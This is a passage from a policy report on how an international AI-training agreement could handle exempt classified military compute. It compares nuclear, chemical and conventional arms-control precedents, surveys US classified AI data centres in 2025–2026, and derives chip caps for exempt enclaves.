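- The suspension lasts only while the material is in the military activity. State and agency define the period or circumstances "to the extent possible", and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.
- The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material in the country, and of any exports.
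- The agency has to agree to the arrangement, but only to its timing, procedures and reporting. It does not approve the military activity or receive classified knowledge of it.

The fourth condition is a useful model for an enclave. A state could report the total number and types of its exempt chips without revealing their uses or individual locations. But under paragraph 14 the state only has to report the total, and the paragraph includes no way to check it. The agency will know how much material left safeguards, because it measured the material until then. After that it must rely on the state's reports, unless the arrangement adds further checks.

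A dishonest state could use the paragraph 14 exemption to obtain material for a bomb. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, calls the paragraph a loophole and expects the submarine programmes of Australia, Brazil and South Korea to put several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium outside safeguards. Some of that will be weapons-grade. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as enough for one nuclear device, so a thousand kilograms would be enough for 40. No state has abused the exemption in this way, but that is weak evidence that it is safe, because no state has used it. VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, found that no state had made a paragraph 14 arrangement in the five decades since the provision was written, and Australia, Brazil and South Korea are still negotiating or preparing to negotiate.

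Brazil has worked on a nuclear submarine for decades and plans to fuel it with its own low-enriched uranium, which is much harder to use in a weapon. Its safeguards agreement has an equivalent of paragraph 14 that provides for "special procedures". The IAEA (2024) reported that its staff visited the relevant facilities in 2022 and then proposed safeguards measures designed to protect sensitive information while still giving assurance that nobody was diverting fuel from the submarine or its prototype reactor. This is close to what an inspectorate would need at an AI enclave, but the details are confidential, and Rauf reports that even the IAEA's member states do not clearly understand the procedures. They will not see the procedures applied to a submarine soon, because the first boat is 13 years behind schedule, according to Petrov (2026) in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding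 Falls Short*.

Australia's case is more contentious because its fuel will be weapons-grade. Under AUKUS, a pact with Britain and the United States announced in 2021, it is to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines. Their reactors will arrive as complete welded units with enough fuel for the life of the vessel. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium, reprocess fuel or open the reactors. Rauf doubts that these promises are irreversible. Cheating would still be slow, because Australia would have to cut into a sealed reactor and then build a plant to extract the uranium from the fuel, whereas an enclave has no such physical barrier.

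Five years after the announcement, the Australian arrangement is still unfinished. FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) states that the three governments regard the arrangement as a technical matter for Australia and the agency's staff to negotiate in confidence, and that it will go to the IAEA's board "for appropriate action" once those two have agreed. China wants all member states to take part and has repeatedly put AUKUS on the board's agenda, and the three governments accuse it of political interference. China has its own reasons to obstruct a rival alliance's submarines, but its question about who approves an exemption is fair, because Paragraph 14 requires the agreement of "the Agency" without specifying whether that means its staff or its governing board. VCDNP reads the original negotiations as meaning that the agency's head may consult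 the board but does not have to.

The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reported in September that South Korea, too, had formally asked to begin consultations, with the aim of launching a submarine in the mid-2030s. According to Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026), China objected at the board meeting on 18 November and again asked for a decision by all member states. The United States replied that the IAEA already had the authority to negotiate. Rauf points out that South Korea once failed to report experiments with uranium enrichment and plutonium separation, which the IAEA's head described in 2004 as a matter of serious concern. Any state with the standard agreement can invoke Paragraph 14, whatever its past record.

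The AUKUS governments first said that their arrangement would set the highest standard for everyone. After objections, mainly from China, they said instead that it would apply only to their own programme. Other states will probably treat it as a precedent anyway. A loosely worded exemption for AI chips could likewise cause no trouble for years, then lead to a dispute when a state first tried to use it. Negotiators could avoid part of that dispute by deciding in advance who approves an enclave and what other states may learn about it.

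### The American national security exclusion

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at sites next to the ones they had been visiting. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which states declare more of their nuclear activities and inspectors can visit more places. The United States signed its version in 1998 and brought it into force in 2009. As a recognised nuclear power, it had no obligation to accept the protocol, but did so largely to encourage states without nuclear weapons to accept it too. Those states did not want their companies to face requirements that American companies avoided.

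The American text follows the standard protocol closely but adds a national security exclusion. Under Article 1, the United States applies the protocol except where this would give the agency access to activities of "direct national security significance", or to locations and information associated with them. The United States alone decides what qualifies, and it may instead admit inspectors to such places on restricted terms.

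In principle, the United States could use this clause to hide any activity from the IAEA, and other states would have no way of knowing. Unlike paragraph 14, the exclusion does not require the United States to report how much it is withholding, and the IAEA cannot appeal. Because the United States is allowed to have nuclear weapons, concealing a weapons laboratory from the IAEA would not violate any limit. It is therefore hard to see what would count as abuse of the clause, which is why nobody has had to settle a dispute about it.

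For that reason the exclusion is a poor model for AI, although an American negotiator would have an obvious reason to propose it. In an agreement on AI training, the United States would itself be promising to stop doing something. The same wording would let it decide, alone and without telling anyone, which of its data centres the other parties could check, and it could break its promise in the ones it excluded. China and every other party would presumably demand the same right.

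In 2009 the US government mistakenly posted on a public website a 266-page draft of its declaration under the protocol. The draft was marked as sensitive and gave details of hundreds of civilian nuclear sites. Although the inspectorate was not responsible for the leak, a military with a similar list of its chips could cite the leak as a reason to keep the list short.

### Challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention

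The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, by contrast exempts no secret sites. It bans chemical weapons completely but allows some work with the same chemicals, including military research on protection against them. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals for all permitted purposes. The main facility that makes them may not use a reaction vessel larger than 100 litres, and the combined volume of its larger vessels may not exceed 500 litres. These equipment limits make it difficult to produce a military stockpile even if the operators want to, much as a capacity cap would limit the largest training run in an enclave.

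A state might still make chemical weapons at an undeclared site, such as an ammunition depot or an air base. Another member that suspects this can demand a challenge inspection of any location in that state, and the host has no right to refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons carries out the inspection unless its 41-member executive council votes to stop it, by a three-quarters majority, within 12 hours.

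The host protects its other secrets through managed access. It may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to a yes-or-no test for banned substances. It may also ask inspectors to choose a random sample of buildings instead of visiting all of them. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion another way. Britain tested this approach in practice inspections at its own military sites while negotiators were drafting the Convention.

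The timetable is also a compromise. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It can then negotiate over the boundary of the site and take up to 108 hours from their arrival to let them inside. Within 12 hours of their arrival, however, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, and inspectors can later watch the exits and search departing lorries. Four and a half days is enough time to hide documents, but it is less likely to be enough to remove a production line unnoticed or clean every trace of nerve agent from a building.

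No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The threat of inspection is unlikely to have deterred every violation, since the United States has publicly accused Russia, Syria, Iran and Myanmar of violating the Convention and still never requested one. An accuser may hesitate because a request could reveal its intelligence sources, a clean result would embarrass it and strengthen the accused, and the accused might retaliate by demanding an inspection in return. The first request will also look more hostile the longer states go without making one.

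The host might also refuse to cooperate. The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the President deny any inspection that might threaten national security, a power the Convention itself does not contain. A domestic law that the other parties had no part in writing could likewise close an enclave that was formally open to challenge inspection.

An unused right of inspection adds little to the chance of detection. A routine quota would add more, because governments could inspect a site without accusing anyone of cheating. Inspectors under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe carried out thousands of visits on this basis. AI inspectors could similarly visit two or three classified compute enclaves a year, chosen at random, under managed access. States would find such a quota harder to accept than a right they expected nobody to use.

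### Applying the precedents to chips

The Soviet transfer is the nearest precedent for an enclave, because only the organisation that held the tanks changed. A ministry could do the same with chips by taking over a data centre. An AI agreement should be able to adopt the 1991 rule and count every chip in the country, whoever holds it, unless the agreement names an exception. The baseline date needs more care, because the 1991 settlement capped the naval units at what they held on the day of signature, after the transfers had happened. An AI agreement could use a date before the talks began, though the parties might not have reliable records that far back.

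The first serious difference is that an error arms controllers could tolerate in tanks would be far too large in chips. The equipment in dispute in 1990 was equal to about 9% of the tanks, artillery and armoured vehicles that the Soviet Union had declared in the treaty area. That was enough to delay a treaty but not to win a war in Europe. If a state with 5 million AI chips kept the same share out of the count, it would have about 430,000 uncounted chips, more than four times Barnett's larger figure for a frontier training run. Chips are also easier to hide, because a lorry can carry hundreds of them in ordinary packaging, while a tank is big enough to see from the air and usually sits in a known barracks.

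Chips also become outdated much faster than tanks or enriched uranium. An army can use a tank for decades, and enriched uranium stays usable far longer, but an AI chip falls behind within a few years. A hidden stockpile of chips is therefore less of a long-term danger than hidden uranium, since its owner has to keep replacing the chips and each purchase is another chance of discovery. Rapid improvement also makes a simple count unreliable. If a state replaced 10,000 old chips in an enclave with 10,000 new ones of three times the capacity, the inventory would show no growth. The conventional forces treaty had the same weakness because it counted modern and old tanks equally, but no new tank was worth three of its predecessors. Drafters would do better to set the limit in H100-equivalents than in number of chips.

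The most important difference is that nuclear and chemical work contaminates the place where it happens, while training leaves no such trace on a chip. In 2003 IAEA inspectors found particles of enriched uranium in samples from a Tehran workshop, although Iran had renovated the building before letting them in. The operators of a training run can stop it, copy the weights to a few drives and load permitted work within hours of hearing that inspectors are on their way. The Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable for challenge inspections would give them more than four days, and the host could then log off the computers before anyone entered the room. But it would be hard to take thousands of chips out past the inspectors at the gate in that time. A challenge inspection could therefore test a declared inventory reasonably well, although it would come too late to catch a forbidden run.

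## Classified AI compute in 2025 and 2026, and the laws that exempt it

Inspectors would probably reach an enclave too late to catch a forbidden training run, so the risk depends largely on how many chips are inside, a number governments do not publish. Classified data centres are the obvious candidates for an exemption. Most of the public evidence about them comes from the United States, where companies advertise their government contracts, officials talk to reporters and journalists can sue for documents. American agencies are trying to expand these sites quickly, mainly because soldiers and intelligence analysts want to use commercial AI models on secret data.

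### A chip shortage at the spy agencies

By May 2026 the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the intelligence agencies, according to a New York Times story republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*. Congress still had to approve that request, but officials were also moving $800 million from other purposes to get computing capacity sooner. Most details of intelligence spending are in a classified annex to the budget, so there might be no public record of an approval.

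Part of the money was for data centres that could house Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, a much more powerful successor to the H100. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed it, and without it the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had trouble testing or using those versions on their classified networks. Grace Blackwell needs a great deal of electricity and liquid cooling, and the agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years for suitable buildings. They could not simply take over a commercial data centre, because classified ones are physically separate, follow stricter security rules, and have networks that never connect to the public internet. The agencies would have faced a long wait even if Congress had provided the funding at once.

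As a stopgap, the White House chief of staff let the NSA keep using Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that can also run on older chips. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company insisted on contract terms against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

The story relies on unnamed current and former officials, who would have a reason to stress a shortage if they want a larger budget. The White House refused to discuss it. But the explanation is believable, because problems with power and cooling have delayed commercial data centres too.

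The same delays would slow a government that wanted to move a restricted training run into a properly accredited classified site, though perhaps less than the agencies' experience suggests. Accreditation protects secret data, and a model trained on ordinary text and code contains none. A government intent on cheating could therefore skip most of the security rules and just keep inspectors out of a commercial data hall, but it would still need the electricity and cooling.

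### Commercial companies build the classified clouds

American intelligence agencies mostly run their classified models in the data centres of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services. Amazon opened its first Top Secret region, a group of data centres isolated from other networks, in 2014 and its first Secret region in 2017. On 24 November 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), it announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for the US government. Construction was due to start in 2026 and to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity.

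Only part of that would be classified, because the total also covers GovCloud, which handles sensitive but unclassified government work. Amazon did not say how much would go to each of the three kinds of region. It did say that agencies would get tools for training models, along with its own Trainium chips and Nvidia's.

Other companies want a share of this business. On 30 July 2026 CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to the biggest AI developers, announced a partnership with the defence contractor Leidos. Constantin (2026) reports in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that CoreWeave will install its AI platform in data centres accredited as Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities, the sealed rooms where agencies store and analyse intelligence. Leidos will handle the accreditation and security. Constantin says the constraint is clearance rather than chips.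 That differs from the account of the $9 billion request, but they could both be right, because the CIA can't use chips without an approved building to house them.

Koopmanschap and Barten could trace most frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but a company's total does not show how many of its chips are in classified data halls. If Amazon moved 20,000 chips from a commercial region to a Top Secret one, its total would stay the same. An agreement would need an inventory of each site and a record of every transfer between sites.

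Private companies can also use these clouds. In mid-2026 Amazon introduced a service that lets defence contractors run their own classified workloads, rather than the government's. Northrop Grumman, which makes bombers and missiles, was the first to use it. Amazon says an engineer might, for example, use the service to train models on sensitive operational data. In the same announcement, Amazon offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits, available until October 2030, for moving their computing into its cloud. It also described a new classified cloud for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons.

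An agreement that exempted every workload on a classified network would exempt a contractor's research as well as the army's. An exemption for every site on military land could be even wider. *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reported that by June 2026 a House defence spending bill included language requiring scrutiny of proposed data centres on military bases. Drafters could avoid both problems by listing each exempt hall by name, with its capacity, and leaving everything else under ordinary monitoring.

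### Running models on secret networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks. The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reports that the agreements cover Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's standard for cloud systems that process classified data, and Impact Level 7, for top secret and other highly sensitive material. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the companies were already on contract and others were still settling details.

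These agreements cover running finished models. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud deployment with the company's own safety software and security-cleared staff. The agreement does not cover the NSA or the department's other intelligence agencies, which would need a separate one.

The Pentagon needs classified computing for AI it uses in combat. Its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in May that American forces had used Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, in strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a Chinese analysis of American military AI, cites the remark as a sign that these tools have moved far beyond office work. But by May more than 1.3 million personnel had also used the Pentagon's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, which handles only unclassified material.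 An exemption for "military AI" would cover that platform too, though the Pentagon would risk much less by letting inspectors see the chips it runs on.

The software on classified networks can also change quickly for reasons unrelated to training. After their dispute, the Pentagon set out to replace Anthropic's models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved, including everything on Maven. If an outside observer had noticed unusual activity at one of these sites during the summer, a change of supplier would have been a good innocent explanation.

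Running a frontier model on an isolated network also requires keeping a copy of its weights there. A government that wanted to break a training limit could therefore continue training that model instead of starting from scratch. OpenAI's terms would make this difficult to do without the company's knowledge, but they are a contract, which the company and the government could agree to change without having to tell any foreign government.

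### Plans to train on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon planned to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, the models could answer questions about classified documents but did not learn from them. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would happen in accredited data centres, where technicians would combine a copy of an existing model with classified material such as surveillance reports. They would first test the method on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance.

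Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* named OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as the likely suppliers. It also relayed a warning from Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, that if the whole department used one model trained on classified data, people could obtain secrets from it that they weren't cleared to see. To prevent this, an agency might train a separate version for each group of users, which would mean many small training jobs instead of one large one.

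Nine months later, there is still no public confirmation that this training has begun. The best documents so far are more than 400 pages of Pentagon contracts, which The Intercept sued to get and described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). They cover deals worth up to $200 million each that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed in July 2025. One stated aim was "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. That could include training on classified data, or it could mean only improving the instructions and software around an unchanged model. Later versions of the contracts add deliverables whose descriptions the government blacked out.

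There is contrary evidence, but only for the Pentagon's unclassified systems. A military version of ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil around the end of August 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would not use the data in it to train models.

Adapting a finished model normally takes much less computing than creating one, so the March plan could probably go ahead under most of the proposed limits on training, but it would make those limits harder to check. Any sign of training would be suspicious in an enclave that only ran models, but once enclaves have permission to train, hiring training specialists or installing very fast links between chips is weak evidence of a violation. Permitted and restricted jobs would differ in size, which is hard to judge from outside. Developers have also been spending a growing share of their computing on adapting models after their initial training, so knowing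 that an enclave only fine-tunes models is less reassuring than it would have been in 2023.

Negotiators could ban all training in enclaves and require the military to do its fine-tuning in a monitored building. An intelligence agency would almost certainly refuse, because the training data would be what it wanted to protect. A lower training limit for enclaves than for civilian sites seems easier to obtain, although it would depend even more on capping the enclaves' chips.

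### How much computing the classified sites could hold

The published figures can be roughly converted into H100-equivalents. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, $9 billion would buy roughly 290,000. The size of Amazon's programme is given in electrical power, which can be converted using Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of about 10,000 H100-equivalents to 10 megawatts.

| Programme | Published figure | Approximate H100-equivalents |
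|---|---|---|
| Money moved from other purposes, May 2026 | $800 million | 26,000 |
| Chip request for intelligence agencies, May 2026 | $9 billion | 290,000 |
| Amazon's government expansion, November 2025 | 1.3 gigawatts | 1.3 million |

These numbers could be too high, because some of the $9 billion would go to buildings, power and cooling, and an unknown part of Amazon's expansion is for unclassified work or non-AI computing. They could also be too low, because newer chips do more computing than an H100 for the same money and electricity. The rows cannot be added together, since the agencies use Amazon's cloud and might spend some of their money there. Even so, if a tenth of Amazon's planned capacity became classified AI computing, that would be about 130,000 H100-equivalents, more than Barnett's larger figure for training a frontier model.

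No public evidence shows anyone training a frontier model from scratch at a classified American site. The July 2025 contracts look too small to pay for it. The shortage reported in May also makes it unlikely that the intelligence agencies were training one on their cloud networks, where they were struggling just to run the newest models. But this reasoning doesn't apply to the nuclear weapons laboratories, which have their own classified computers. The largest, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was built to simulate nuclear weapons and contains more than 40,000 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 at the arithmetic used in training. El Capitan could train a frontier model by Barnett's smaller figure of 10,000 chips, but there is no public evidence that it has.

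This absence of evidence offers little reassurance, because the government has no reason to hide a training run in an enclave until an agreement restricts training elsewhere.

The growth of these sites is also weak evidence of bad intentions, because a government would buy Grace Blackwells and build liquid-cooled halls whether it wanted to analyse more intercepts or keep a reserve of unmonitored chips for later. Officials may not have decided between these uses, and their successors could change the decision. But an agency that has just spent $9 billion on chips will resist a cap that makes it switch some of them off, so a low cap would be easier to negotiate before the new halls open.

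### What is known about China

Too little is public about China for even a rough estimate of this kind. The People's Liberation Army publishes some of its purchasing notices, and researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have used them to study which companies and institutes sell AI to the army. The notices leave out the most secret purchases and give few details about where the army runs the software it buys.

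It is unclear how far the Chinese military relies on civilian data centres. Some reliance is plausible, because Beijing has a long-standing policy of making civilian technology available to the armed forces, called military-civil fusion. If the military rents much of its computing from commercial firms, monitoring those firms would cover more military work than equivalent monitoring would in the United States. China would then have a strong reason to ask for halls exempt from monitoring inside commercial data centres, or to move military work out of them before an agreement took effect. If the military mostly uses its own data centres, the problem is closer to the American one, except that outsiders know much less about the facilities.

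As of May 2026, American export controls barred Nvidia from selling Blackwell chips to China, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, so a Chinese enclave would probably hold Chinese chips, older American ones or smuggled ones. An owner of smuggled chips would not want to list them in a civilian register and could conveniently keep them in an enclave closed to inspectors. China might therefore want a generous exemption even if it had no plan for a forbidden training run.

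The imbalance in public information could become an obstacle in negotiations. The scholars at Fudan University put together a detailed picture of American military AI from press releases, news reports and congressional hearings, yet they complain that outside researchers, journalists and even some members of Congress cannot get full technical details about classified networks. An American researcher studying China would have far less to work with. Washington would probably demand a fuller declaration from Beijing to make up the difference, and Beijing could reply that it was being asked to reveal more than it would learn.

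### Exclusions already in European law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has the best-known military exclusion. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of organisation they entrust with the task. It also does not apply to AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion covers any type of organisation, so a private contractor can benefit as well as a ministry.

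The word "exclusively" is the main limit on the exemption. Under the Act's introductory recitals, a military system comes back under the rules if someone uses it for civilian purposes, even temporarily, and a system sold for both military and civilian use is subject to them from the start. So a company could not avoid the Act by also selling its civilian chatbot to an army.

This works tolerably well for a law about how people use products, but it would work badly for a limit on training. A state could train a model in an enclave for a purely military purpose, which the Act excludes, and later copy the weights to a civilian company. The Act would then cover the civilian use, but the training would already be over. Article 2(3) also doesn't require member states to tell each other how many exempt systems they have or how much computing those systems use, whereas the nuclear rule requires states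 to report the total amount of exempt material.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States was among the first to sign. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law has three relevant exclusions, all in Article 3:

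- A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. Those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions.
- Matters of national defence are outside the convention altogether.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also outside, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

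The last exclusion would cover most training runs, including civilian ones, because a model in training is not yet available to anyone. The convention therefore offers almost nothing for an agreement on training to build on. Its national security clause is drafted slightly better than the EU's because it attaches conditions to the exempt work, but nobody outside the government concerned can check that those conditions are met.

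The two texts matter as precedents. Neither limits training, so their exclusions don't create a loophole in a training limit. But the governments that recently negotiated these exclusions will probably propose similar wording in talks on training, where an exclusion defined by purpose would be much more dangerous.

### American proposals and talks with China

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. A ban like this can be enforced at classified sites only if it binds federal agencies as well as companies and authorizes officials with the right clearances to inspect those sites. Even then, other countries would have to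 trust those officials, because a domestic law gives foreign inspectors no access.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a narrower law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The leading AI companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories, and the government could block a dangerous training run. The proposal is directed at companies and would be a poor check on a government's own run, because the government would be deciding whether to block itself. The evaluators might still help indirectly, because they would have a fair chance of noticing if a company lent several hundred researchers and a large share of its chips to a classified project.

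Talks between the United States and China have so far dealt with how armed forces use AI. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, without giving details, and China called in its account of the meeting for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement. Even a written version would not restrict enclaves, because both countries could keep a human in every military decision and still train models of any size on classified chips.

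## How much exempt capacity is too much

An agreement that can't control what happens on classified chips can still limit how many there are. Negotiators would set that limit by working backwards from the largest training run they are prepared to leave possible inside the enclaves. The calculation is easy, but its inputs are uncertain, and armed forces will want many more chips for inference than a strict cap allows.

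### From chips to training runs

The largest run that an enclave can finish is

C = N × p × u × T

Here C is the size of the run in FLOP, N is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, u is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, and T is the length of the run in seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second but might reach only 40% of that during training, because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. At that rate, one H100 does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day.

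According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to produce Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. A run of that size requires 160,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, or 40,000 for a year. An enclave with 500,000 could finish it in 29 days. American intelligence agencies could buy about 290,000 with their $9 billion, enough to finish it in about 50 days.

Grok 4 may be the wrong model to base a cap on. Training runs for frontier language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a run on that trend would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026 and needed 800,000 chips for 90 days. But a cap has to prevent the smallest dangerous run, and some very capable models come from much smaller runs. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the later stages of training, according to a company disclosure reported on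 the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest ones could still have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models. Even so, some of the models that stayed within 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier when they came out, and 8,000 chips could do that much computation in a year.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Example | H100-equivalents for 90 days | H100-equivalents for a year |
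|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Prohibition drafted by Scher and colleagues | 320 | 80 |
| 10²⁶ | Ceiling for most Claude models of 2026 | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | 160,000 | 40,000 |
| 10²⁷ | Loosest prohibition in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison | 320,000 | 80,000 |

The chips may also be faster than assumed above. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers used in the formula, and Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% use when they estimate the cost of training runs. On those assumptions, each chip does 2.5 times as much, and the number of chips needed for Grok 4 falls from 40,000 to 16,000.

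Drafters also have to guess how long a cheating state would let a training run last. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Commercial developers have a reason to stop after some months, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake them. A state using a capped enclave can't add chips, and if the agreement slows everyone else down, it loses less by waiting. It seems safer to assume a run of at least a year. Assuming 90 days instead would make the cap four times as large.

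### Splitting a run between enclaves

Suppose an agreement allows 1,000 chips in each enclave and a state has forty enclaves. The state can then hold 40,000 chips without breaking the limit. If it can spread a training run across the sites efficiently, it could within a year match the compute used to train Grok 4. A limit on each enclave therefore does little to prevent large training runs unless the agreement also caps the total number of chips or restricts the links between sites.

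In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data, and the sites regularly combine their changes. Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion weights, which occupy about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Sending them once over a link of 25 gigabits per second takes a little over four minutes, while chips in one building can update the weights every few seconds. Sites that exchanged all the weights after each update would spend nearly all their time waiting. But researchers have developed methods that let each site train independently for longer, and if the sites exchange weights only every few hours, a four-minute transfer slows training very little.

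The largest successful decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1% of the size of a frontier run, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. That is reassuring about amateurs with scattered computers, but it is weak evidence about a defence ministry, which could put a thousand chips at each site and lay its own fibre between them.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification should track chips rather than data centres. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide each group of 5,000, and eight such groups would make up the 40,000. The same reasoning supports a national cap on total enclave capacity, because it would then matter much less how the state divides its chips among buildings. Close allies might still pool their enclaves, so the agreement would also have to forbid joint training or set a limit for the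 alliance.

### Why the cap has to fall

A cap that is low enough when states sign the agreement will become too high, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. If the computation needed falls threefold each year, the cap must fall at the same rate to stay equally strict. A cap of 40,000 chips would have to drop to about 13,000 after one year and 4,400 after two. Threefold is at the low end of published estimates. At the high end, sixtyfold, the cap would leave the armed forces with about 670 chips after one year and 11 after two.

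Cuts on that scale would be very hard to negotiate one at a time, since each would require a military to give up equipment it was using. It might be better to schedule automatic reductions that the parties could suspend only by agreement. The schedule could still be badly wrong, because nobody knows how quickly methods will improve.

Measuring the cap in electrical power would make the problem worse. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip performance for the same power improves about 1.6-fold a year. A site with a fixed power supply could hold about 2.6 times as much computing capacity after two years. If training methods also improved threefold a year, the site could then match an enclave with 23 times its original capacity. A cap in H100-equivalents would prevent the part of this growth that comes from better chips.

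Governments could also try to slow the improvement in methods. The draft by Scher and colleagues would do this by restricting research into better training algorithms. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario would instead make research public and have most progress come from larger training runs on monitored chips. backslashN objects that this depends on monitoring every cluster big enough to use the published methods and, citing Anthropic's figures, that smaller clusters may soon be big enough, if they aren't already. An exemption makes this objection stronger, because an enclave is a large cluster that nobody monitors and its operators could read the published research.

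No schedule of reductions would work forever. Astral Codex Ten predicts that agreements between states that distrust each other will become impossible once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, since anyone could hide a few machines of that size. Governments would still have to make AI safer during the years a falling cap could give them.

### Starting from a finished model

The figures so far are for an enclave that trains a model from scratch. Fine-tuning an existing model takes much less computation because its weights already encode most of what is required, such as grammar and general knowledge.

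As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per weight per token, where a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens of intelligence reports would take 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 15,000 times less, and sixteen H100s could do that in under five days. Any cap high enough to keep an enclave useful will therefore also allow fine-tuning. Negotiators would do better to accept this and concentrate on larger training jobs.

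Drafters could easily overlook continued training of an existing model, which falls between light fine-tuning and training a new model. Suppose the limit is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and an enclave holds a model that a company legally trained with 4 × 10²⁶. The operators need only another 10²⁶ to reach the limit, which takes 8,000 chips for a year instead of the 40,000 needed to train from scratch. The agreement should therefore count the computation already used to train a model toward the training limit. Negotiators should also base the cap on how much further training they could tolerate, since the enclaves are likely to contain the best available models.

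### The proposal for 16 chips

The strictest proposal, drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would cover any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) says the limit was meant to be one that ordinary people would never break by accident but that would stop anyone from linking unmonitored groups to train a dangerous model. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, work together on a job, or are in machines whose links carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total. That speed is slower than the connections inside AI clusters but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre.

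Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Five such groups could reach it in a year if they lost no time exchanging data. The draft forbids them to work together, but an inspector who found one group might be unable to prove that it was part of a larger network.

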